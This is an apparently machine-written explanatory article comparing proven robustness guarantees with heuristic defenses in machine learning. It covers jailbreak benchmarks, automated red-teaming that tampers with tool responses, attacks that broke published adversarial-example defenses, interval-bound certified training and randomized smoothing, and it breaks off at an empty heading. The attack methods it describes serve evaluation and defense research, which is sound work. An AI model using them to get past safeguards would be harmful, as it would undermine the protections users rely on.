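# Guaranteed bounds and heuristic defenses in AI safety: where proofs have replaced testing and where they have not

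## Guarantees, heuristics and what it takes for one to replace the other

AI developers can support a safety claim with a guaranteed bound or a heuristic defense. A guaranteed bound is a limit on error or failure that follows by proof from stated assumptions and holds for every attack or input within them. A heuristic defense is a protection justified by having held up in the tests tried so far. Most protections in use are heuristic. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that designers in modern cryptography can often prove an algorithm secure under certain conditions, whereas no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt many safeguards because they "appear to work in practice".

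### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and red-teaming

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers fooled simple spam filters this way in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed that neural networks could be fooled too. Later attacks used physical objects, such as black and white stickers on a road sign or printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such inputs take little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance. A model can therefore do well on thousands of ordinary test images even though a tiny change to any of them would make it fail.

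A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a language model to produce something it would normally refuse. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 hazardous prompts, first in plain form and then rewritten with eleven jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models were slightly safer under attack, perhaps because they detected the jailbreak or could not interpret the rewritten request. All the techniques were already known, so 18.65% is not an upper bound on the rate a new technique could produce.

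Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Much of it is now automated. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a setup in which one model writes the attacks, a second is the target, and a third judges whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful output. Developers also train models on the attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that edits, for example, the tool responses a model reads during a task, so that the model learns to withstand the tampering. Attacks that worked on one model often failed on another, which suggests that surviving a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a new model is robust.

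### How published defenses kept breaking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. The attacker takes a step that way, pulls the image back inside the permitted range of changes, and repeats. The standard version of this search is projected gradient descent (PGD). By 2018 researchers normally tested new defenses against such attacks, and several passed.

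Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one leading conference, all meant to resist an attacker with full access to the model. Seven had passed testing because they made the gradient unusable for finding adversarial examples, which still existed. Some added a preprocessing step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

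Simple attacks got around this. A preprocessing step that cleans up an image barely changes it, so the attackers ran the step as usual but computed the gradient as if it did nothing. For the randomized defenses, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They circumvented six of the seven defenses completely and one partly, and reduced the accuracy of four of the seven to 0% when those defenses were used on their own. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs generated during training, did much better, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The new attacks did not invalidate its inventors' claims.

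The obvious remedy was to test against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and designs the attack against it. Almost no defense papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they examined, using only techniques already in the literature. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Defenders often made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. Because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of evaluation cannot be automated.

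They chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, and some of the defenses kept part of their accuracy. Still, the result is a strong reason to doubt a defense whose only adaptive tests came from its own inventors. The episode reflects an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues had already noted: an attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. No amount of testing can show that, but a proof can. Two defenses at the 2018 conference came with proofs, and Athalye and colleagues left both out of their study.

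### Bounding the worst case from both sides

What would such a proof have to establish? Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the usual formulation. Fix a perturbation set S, the changes to an input that the robustness claim covers, such as every pixel moving by at most 8/255 of its full range. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, x for an input with correct label y, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Robust training then means solving

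min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change δ that hurts most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: choose parameters that keep even that worst loss small. If the inner maximum is small enough at some input, no allowed change can fool the model there.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) explains, and hard cases often remain infeasible on any reasonable computing budget. In practice, researchers approximate the maximum from above or below.

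An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since the true maximum is at least as high as any loss the attacker reaches. Adversarial training minimizes this lower bound. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think the bound was close to the true maximum, because when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly. They conceded that the search might have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

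A relaxation approximates the inner maximum from above. It replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it, and computes the worst case over the larger set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes two properties of a relaxation. It is sound if it includes every output that can occur, which makes the bound true, and tight if it adds few outputs that cannot occur, which makes the bound useful. Interval bound propagation, the relaxation that takes the least compute, carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer.

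Suppose a classifier scores a photograph 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", a margin of 2. An attack finds an allowed change that cuts the margin to 0.4, so the worst-case margin is 0.4 or less. A loose relaxation proves only that the margin cannot fall below −0.7, so the label might still flip, which happens when the margin is negative. A tighter relaxation raises the lower bound to 0.1, which gives the photograph a certificate, a proof for one input that the model's output stays the same throughout the perturbation set.

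Over a whole test set, each approximation gives a percentage. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly after the strongest available attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that are classified correctly and have a certificate. The first is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the second is a lower bound. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports both for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. For networks trained for certification, 36.40% of images were still classified correctly under attack and 35.05% had certificates, so the true figure lies within a range of 1.35 percentage points.

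An adversarially trained network in the same work did better on every measure except certified accuracy. It classified 78.16% of unaltered images correctly, against about 55% for the certifiable networks, and 41.62% correctly under attack, but its certified accuracy was 0.0%. Because verifying such networks is so slow, De Palma computed the certified accuracy on only the first 500 test images, allowing up to ten minutes for each. A lower bound of 0% holds for any classifier, so it is vacuous, meaning too loose to rule out anything that matters. The network might resist attack on four images in ten or on none. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A model may be hard to fool with no way to prove it, and a simple linear classifier is easy to certify even when the certificates cover only tiny changes to the input.

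### Four kinds of guarantee

Guarantees in this field differ in what is random and what they assume, and they are easy to confuse.

A deterministic worst-case certificate assumes only that the change to the input lies within the perturbation set. It holds with certainty for every such change, including ones no attacker has thought of. It proves that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct, so a model that is wrong about an image can be provably wrong throughout the neighborhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that an image an attacker has already tampered with can also receive a certificate, so having one does not show that an input is clean.

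Some certificates hold only with high probability over the method's own sampling. The main example is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote on the label. The certificate still covers the worst change an attacker could choose within the set, but an unlucky batch of the defender's noise can make the vote look more lopsided than it really is and produce a false certificate. The defender sets the chance of this in advance and can make it very small by using more copies. The method assumes that the noise draws are independent and that the attacker cannot influence them.

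Average coverage is a weaker guarantee. Coverage is the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the true one, where both the past cases used for calibration and the new case are random. Conformal prediction, the usual way to guarantee it, assumes that these cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. An attacker who selects or alters the new case breaks this assumption. Even when it holds, the guarantee is only an average, so 90% coverage could mean 100% on the easiest four-fifths of cases and 50% on the rest.

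The remaining kind is a confidence limit on a failure rate. A tester runs trials, counts the failures, and computes the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the count. The randomness comes from the trials, which have to be independent draws from the distribution of inputs the system will meet in use. The person or program judging the outputs also has to recognize a failure. The method works without access to the model's internals, which makes it the natural choice for large language models.

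### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The standard exact limit of this type is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Suppose n independent trials produce k failures, and the tester accepts a risk α of setting the limit too low. The one-sided upper limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is exactly α. At any higher failure rate, that chance is less than α.

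With no failures the formula becomes very simple. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to α and solving for p gives an upper limit of

1 − α^(1/n).

For 100 clean trials at 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. A system that fails about 3 times in 100 could therefore still pass all 100 trials. A single failure would raise the limit to 4.66%. For larger n the zero-failure limit is close to 3/n, so ten times as many clean trials reduce the limit by a factor of about ten.

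The 95% means that if testers repeatedly apply the procedure to independent samples, the limit will fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The calculation does not correct for a bad sample. Red-team attempts that share a prompt or a template tend to succeed or fail together, and counting each as a separate trial makes the calculated limit too low. The average failure rate also hardly matters to an attacker who has found the one prompt in ten thousand that works, because they can send it every time.

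### When a guarantee can displace a heuristic

A guarantee replaces a heuristic defense only when a deployed system relies on the guarantee instead. Outperforming the heuristic in a paper is not enough. Three tests help determine whether a guarantee has replaced a heuristic.

Whether a bound is non-vacuous depends on its use as well as its value. A failure rate of at most 3% may be acceptable for sorting mail, but in a service that answers a million requests a day it allows up to 30,000 failures daily.

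A bound may not cover the threats that occur in practice. Most certificates concern small numerical changes to an input, but real attackers can use other methods. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimization. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. A proof about pixel changes of 8/255 covers none of these attacks. Cullen and colleagues note that even a slight rotation of an image usually falls outside such a perturbation set.

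A deployed system relies on a guarantee when the guarantee changes how the system operates. For example, the system might withhold an automatic decision when no certificate is available, or an operator might drop an older safeguard because the proof has made it unnecessary. A product that computes a certificate but acts the same way whether or not the certificate exists is still relying on something else. Cullen and colleagues worry about operators dropping safeguards, because a deployer who hears "guaranteed" may see no need for other security measures and would then have no protection against attacks that the proof never covered.

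## Interval bounds against adversarial training in image classifiers

Image classification allows the most direct comparison between guaranteed bounds and heuristic defenses, because researchers test both on the same photographs and perturbation sets. The leading heuristic is adversarial training. The alternative, certified training, uses proven bounds during training so that a program called a verifier can later prove many of the network's predictions stable.

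### Adversarial training step by step

In adversarial training with PGD, the training program attacks every batch of images before it updates the network. For each image x, it picks a random starting point x′ in the perturbation set and then repeats one step several times:

x′ ← clip( x′ + a · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) ).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, "sign" keeps only its direction, up or down, for each pixel, and a is the step size. "Clip" keeps each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. After the last step, the program feeds the attacked image to the network with its correct label and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss. For the next batch, it computes a new attack against the updated network.

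Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 per image when training on CIFAR-10, which multiplied the computation required by about eight. Single-step versions need much less computation but can collapse partway through training, when a network that resists the one-step attack abruptly loses its resistance to attacks with more steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that avoided this collapse only half the time, and a safeguard that prevented it in all four runs. With the safeguard, a mid-sized network called ResNet-18 correctly classified 50.45% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This result does not guarantee the same accuracy against other attacks.

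Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate.

### Interval bound propagation layer by layer

IBP replaces the search for an attack with arithmetic on intervals. If an attacker may change a pixel with value 0.50 by up to 0.03, IBP represents it as the interval [0.47, 0.53]. Most image classifiers alternate between linear layers, which compute weighted sums, and an activation function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. IBP carries the intervals through each of these steps in turn.

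For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, IBP describes the incoming intervals by their centers μ and radii r. The outgoing intervals have

center Wμ + b and radius |W| r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The radii can only add up, because IBP allows every input to sit at whichever end of its interval is worst. For ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends, so [−2, 2] becomes [0, 2]. After the final layer, it takes the lowest possible score of the correct class and subtracts the highest possible score of each other class. If all the differences are positive, the image has a certificate.

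*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) illustrates interval bounds with the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], ReLU turns that into [0, 2], and subtracting the result from 2 gives [0, 2] again. This proves y is never negative, and here the interval is exact.

The output range computed by interval bound propagation (IBP) is often far from exact. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x in [0.9, 1.1], and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. IBP assigns each neuron the interval [0.9, 1.1], allows one to be at 0.9 while the other is at 1.1, and returns [−0.2, 0.2]. That combination cannot occur because both neurons depend on the same x, but IBP does not track this dependence. In a real network, thousands of neurons share inputs, and the error grows exponentially with depth. For a network trained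 without IBP in mind, the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything useful.

IBP training therefore adjusts the network to make the bound tighter. It computes the loss from the worst-case score differences, starting with a perturbation radius of 0 and gradually increasing it. Since the formula for each interval's radius contains |W|, the absolute values of the weights, training can narrow the intervals only by shrinking weights or switching neurons off, and both restrict what the network can learn.

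### Linear relaxations and branch-and-bound

A linear relaxation keeps the dependence on the input that IBP discards. It bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier values, so terms that should cancel do. In the example, x is always positive, so both neurons output x, and the relaxation correctly computes x − x = 0.

Neurons whose input might be positive or negative, called unstable neurons, are harder to bound. If the input x ranges over [−1, 1], the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of ReLU is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). IBP's rectangle covers four times that area. Subtracting the output of one neuron from that of an identical neuron gives 0, but IBP returns [−1, 1]. The triangle gives [−0.5, 0.5], because at x = 0 it allows any output between 0 and 0.5.

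Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, both neurons output x, and if x is at most 0, both output 0. The difference is 0 in each case, so the bound is exact. On a full network, the verifier splits on one unstable neuron, computes linear bounds for both halves, and discards any half where the bounds prove the label stable. It keeps splitting what remains until nothing is left, it finds a real adversarial example, or time runs out. A verifier is complete if it would always reach the right answer given unlimited time.

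Each split can double the number of cases, so n unstable neurons may require 2ⁿ cases. No known method avoids this on all networks, because deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed example is a quick way to check it, but finding one can be as hard as deciding whether a formula in propositional logic can be made true, since a network can encode the formula by using a ReLU's on and off states as "true" and "false". A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such problems quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

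Verification is slow even for small networks. Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image and spent 1,311 hours verifying the networks they had trained with one method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing their comparison of methods.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

A tighter relaxation can train a worse network. Mao and colleagues compared IBP with CROWN-IBP, which computes the final bounds with a tighter, linear relaxation. At 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.28% for IBP and 32.59% for CROWN-IBP. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP did slightly better, with 57.11% against 55.99%, but newer methods that still use IBP's intervals reached about 64%.

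The usual explanation is that tighter bounds are harder to optimize. They can jump or change direction sharply after small changes in the weights, which makes it hard for gradient-based training to find good weights. IBP's bounds vary more smoothly.

Training also makes IBP's bounds tighter than they would be on an ordinary network. Mao and colleagues measure this tightness using a local linear approximation of the network. They divide the radius of the best possible output interval by the radius that IBP computes, so a ratio of 1 means that IBP's interval is as tight as possible. Networks trained for large perturbations had much higher ratios than networks trained for small ones, but their weights were strongly constrained. When the perturbations were small, the most certifiable networks had ratios close to 0, so IBP alone would certify few of their predictions, but branch-and-bound could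 certify more.

### Losses that combine attacks and intervals

Researchers concluded that training should use less of the interval bound, and several recent methods combine it with an attack. SABR first runs PGD to find a damaging input, then applies IBP only to a small box around that input, inside the full perturbation set. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of two losses,

(1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP,

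so that α = 0 is pure adversarial training and α = 1 is pure IBP. The average lies between a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case loss and is no longer a bound on either side. This does not weaken the guarantee. The verifier examines the finished network, and its proofs hold however the network was trained.

De Palma added a teacher in a method called CC-Dist. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student, the network to be certified. CC-Dist mixes the student's features (the values just before its last layer) under attack with the extreme features that IBP allows, and trains the student to bring this mixture closer to the teacher's features for the unaltered image. The student also trains on a classification loss that mixes attacked and interval-bounded scores.

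AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced in June 2026, is simpler. It uses the teacher only in the attack term:

(1 − α) · KL( teacher on x ‖ student on x′ ) + α · L_IBP.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. The student must give the attacked image x′ the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image x. Standard adversarial training always rewards a larger margin for the correct class, because its loss never reaches 0. A teacher sets a finite target. If it gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 30%, the student's ideal margin is log 2, or about 0.69. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

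Students had to be trained on attacked images to keep the teacher's robustness. Students trained with no interval term and only on the teacher's outputs for clean images had 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.48% for the teacher. Students trained on attacked images had 41.64%.

### What AD-CERT gains and gives up

Melis and colleagues used a seven-layer network for both teacher and student. They tested on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and TinyImageNet (a harder collection of small photographs).

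| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
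| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros for the teachers rest on little evidence. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image and failed on all of the first ten. If those ten images are treated as a random sample, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the share it can verify is 26%. De Palma's zero out of 500, on a similar network, is much stronger evidence, with an upper limit of 0.6%.

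For the student at 8/255, attacked and certified accuracy differ by 0.85 points, meaning that both the attack and the proof failed on fewer than one image in a hundred. The difference is 3.31 points at 2/255 and 2.95 on TinyImageNet. These bounds are tight enough that a better verifier could add very little to certified accuracy.

At 8/255, the student's accuracy is almost 20 points lower than its teacher's on clean images and 5.3 points lower under attack. Mao and colleagues measured 91.27% standard accuracy for the same architecture with ordinary training, so a developer who wants certificates at this radius must accept a classifier that is wrong on 46% of unaltered photographs instead of 9%. On MNIST, the loss of accuracy is almost zero, and at a radius of 0.3 the student does better than its teacher under attack.

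AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is on average only 0.37 points above the best previous result for ReLU networks. CC-Dist comes close at 8/255, with 35.52% certified accuracy and a higher standard accuracy of 55.13%. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, AD-CERT led by as much as 5.4 points at 2/255. CC-Dist's published result trails by only 0.48 points, so most of the larger gap probably comes from the retraining setup, which used AD-CERT's settings and a different teacher.

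SortNet, an older network from 2022, does better at 8/255, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% standard accuracy. Its neurons compute distances instead of weighted sums, which ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. An image is certified if its top score leads the next by more than twice the perturbation radius, so checking it takes only a single run of the network. But SortNet's certified accuracy is about eight points below AD-CERT's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, at 56.94%, and about ten points below on TinyImageNet, at 18.18%.

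### Progress after fair tuning

Many reported advances in certified training shrank when researchers tuned the older methods properly. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, CTBench, with the same training schedule and a systematic search over settings. Plain IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 rose from 52.85% to 55.99%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP's error was 8.15% higher in relative terms than that of the best newer methods in the original publications, and 2.48% higher after tuning.

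At 8/255, the tuned methods had almost the same certified accuracy, 35.28% for IBP and 35.41% for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP's main advantage was in standard accuracy, 54.28% against 48.51%. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy and similarly concluded that certified performance at large radii has improved only marginally since IBP appeared in 2018. They gained more at small perturbations. On TinyImageNet, tuning alone raised MTL-IBP's standard and certified accuracy by about two points each, several times AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist there.

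Even these numbers are probably optimistic. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, every trade-off curve got worse. The certificates remain valid for each tested image, but the percentage overstates how many new images would receive one.

The certified networks also fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with six methods at a radius of 0.3 and found that 452 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified with any of them. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of such images would have been zero. A newer training method may therefore do little for the hardest images.

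### The gap to the best adversarially trained models

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by accuracy under AutoAttack and corrects the figure when a stronger attack succeeds. In 2023 the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 scored 71.07%. The current leader, from 2024, has 93.68% standard accuracy and scores 73.71% under attack, about twice AD-CERT's 36.69% under the same attacks.

Most of the difference comes from size and data. The leader is a very large network, a WideResNet with 94 layers, and its developers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images. Comparing other models shows roughly how the gap builds up:

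- With the same seven layers and no extra data, AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher reaches 41.99%.
- ResNet-18 reaches about 50%, also without extra data.
- A 70-layer WideResNet without extra data reaches 57.14%.
- A later model with the same 70-layer architecture and 50 million synthetic images reaches 70.69%.

Training methods also improved over these years, so the steps do not exactly isolate the effects of model size and data. Still, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only about six points below its teacher's accuracy under attack, and 38 points below the leader's. This leaves open whether certified training can also benefit from larger models and more data.

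In 2024, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tested this in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, using up to 10 million images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10. SortNet's certified accuracy rose to 41.78%, 1.39 points above its published result, and almost all of the improvement came from the first million images. By contrast, in earlier work they cite on adversarial training, going from one million to 100 million generated images added about 2.5 points.

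Adding five million generated images cut MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from 35.08% to 0%, while its standard accuracy rose from 53.69% to 94.60%. PGD quickly found adversarial examples, so the drop reflected a real lack of robustness rather than a slow verifier. Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration once and stopped some verification runs after 24 hours. Better training settings might avoid the drop. The computation required by SortNet's layers grows with the square of their width, and Altstidl and colleagues judged that larger versions would require too much to try.

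Heuristic robustness scores can fall after publication, but certified scores cannot if the proofs are correct. Bunzel lists MeanSparse as the most robust model on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench now lists it at 73.10%, because the substitute-gradient attack that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018 succeeded on more images. Another defense's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused adversarial examples they had made for its base model.

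Standard adversarial training has held up better. The network from Mądry and colleagues' original paper has dropped only slightly, from 47% in 2018 to 44.04% on RobustBench. To bring the current leader down to SortNet's certified 41.78%, a new attack would have to make it misclassify more than two-fifths of the images it now classifies correctly under attack. This is possible, but the record since 2018 makes it unlikely.

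A developer choosing a classifier for perturbations of up to 8/255 has good reason to prefer adversarial training. The certified alternative is about 39 percentage points less accurate on clean images, and its guaranteed accuracy is too low for most uses. The only RobustBench entry labeled verifiably robust ranks 92nd, with 32.24% provable accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues call the limited robustness of certified models a bottleneck for practical adoption.

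A deployed system could instead act only on predictions that have a certificate and send the rest to a person, but this would not be enough. In Altstidl and colleagues' counts for SortNet with generated training data, about 6,200 of the 10,000 test predictions had certificates, and about a third of those were stable but wrong. For ReLU networks, the system would also have to run a verifier on every incoming image, which can take minutes, while classification takes a fraction of a second. The tradeoff is better at smaller radii. AD-CERT's 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255 is a meaningful guarantee, although it covers only changes a quarter as large.

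### Numerical soundness

A certificate is a theorem about a network whose weights and sums are exact real numbers, but computers round them. Single-precision arithmetic, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while subtracting before adding gives 1. If a network contains such a sum, its output may depend on the order in which a chip adds the terms, and a verifier that uses a different order may certify a label that the chip does not produce.

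Rounding errors in ordinary networks are much smaller, around one part in ten million per operation, but they matter when the proven margin is just as small. In 2020 the computer scientists Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this by constructing adversarial images inside regions that a complete verifier had certified as safe.

The standard fix is outward rounding. The verifier rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the exact result always stays inside. For the guarantee to hold on a deployed chip, the intervals must also include the chip's own rounding, for every order of addition it might use. A precaution that needs less computation is to issue a certificate only when the margin is well above an upper limit on the accumulated error.

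Verifiers are also large programs that may contain bugs. Mao and colleagues found several errors in certified training code, all in batch normalization, a step that rescales values using statistics from a batch of images. In some code the statistics changed between the attack and the weight update, so different parts of the loss were computed for slightly different networks, which only a close reading of the code would have revealed. Because verification came after training, these errors could lower accuracy but could not create a false certificate, whereas a similar error in the verifier could. Developers can look for verifier errors by attacking certified images, since one successful attack disproves a certificate. They can also have the verifier write out its proof in a form that a much smaller, separately written program can check.

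A correct proof may apply to a different model from the one in use. Before deployment, engineers often store weights with fewer digits, merge layers, or let a compiler rearrange calculations, and each of these can change the outputs. Similarly, if a product shrinks a photograph before classifying it, a certificate for the classifier covers changes to the smaller image, not to the file an attacker uploads. Engineers can avoid both problems by verifying the exact version that will run, including its preprocessing and arithmetic, and verifying it again after every update.

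## Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks

Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the main ways to certify classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Interval methods have mostly been applied to small images. The two newer methods usually measure an attack by its ℓ2 size, the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1. With an ℓ2 limit of 1, an attacker can move one value across its whole range or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

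### From votes to a radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with fresh Gaussian noise added to every pixel value, and returns the most common answer. The noise has the same standard deviation, σ, for all images.

Certifying one image takes four steps:

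1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. From that count, compute a Clopper–Pearson lower limit p on the true probability that f returns A, accepting a risk α, usually 0.001, that p is too high.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify the radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the center, with a fraction p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 1 for p = 0.84. If σ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.41 when A wins 80,000 of 100,000 votes and about 1.1 when it wins 99,000. The second batch of copies is needed because using the same votes to pick the winner and measure its lead would overstate the lead.

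### Why the formula holds

An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ without changing its shape. The defender knows only that f returns A on a share p of the original cloud. The proof is therefore based on the worst case, which is the classifier that loses the most votes for A when the cloud moves, out of all classifiers with that vote share.

The points farthest along the direction of δ gain the most probability. The worst classifier therefore gives its wrong answers there, and its decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to δ. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

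With a flat boundary, only the noise along δ matters, and that noise follows a one-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation σ. A share p of it lies on A's side, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the attack, A's vote share is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of δ. This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.84 and σ = 0.5, the boundary is about 0.5 away, and an attack of that size produces a tie.

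The argument holds for any f, so smoothing works with networks far too large for a verifier. The radius is also tight in the two-class case, because for any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same vote share would change its answer. Proving a larger radius therefore requires information about f beyond its votes. Many smoothed predictions are stable well beyond their certified radius because real networks are not the worst case.

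### The sampling cost

No finite number of votes can prove that f always returns A. If all n votes agree, the lower limit p is α^(1/n), which puts a ceiling of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) on the radius. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the ceiling rises slowly:

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
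| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Increasing the votes from 100 to 100,000 raises the maximum certifiable radius by a factor of only about 2.5. This ceiling applies even to a classifier that returns A for every image and so never changes its answer. In published results, certified accuracy drops abruptly near the ceiling. With 100,000 votes and σ = 0.25, the ceiling is about 0.95. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the best method on MNIST at that noise level has 96.9% certified accuracy at radius 0.75, and every method has 0% at radius 1.

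Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. They certified 500 images, and at that rate the standard validation set of 50,000 would take about 64 days. The noisy copies are independent, so many chips can share the work, but the total computation stays the same.

Classifying without a certificate takes much less time. With 100 votes, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but g abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can still block an answer. A perturbation inside the certified radius cannot make another class the true winner, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that g keeps abstaining.

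### Smoothing results on ImageNet

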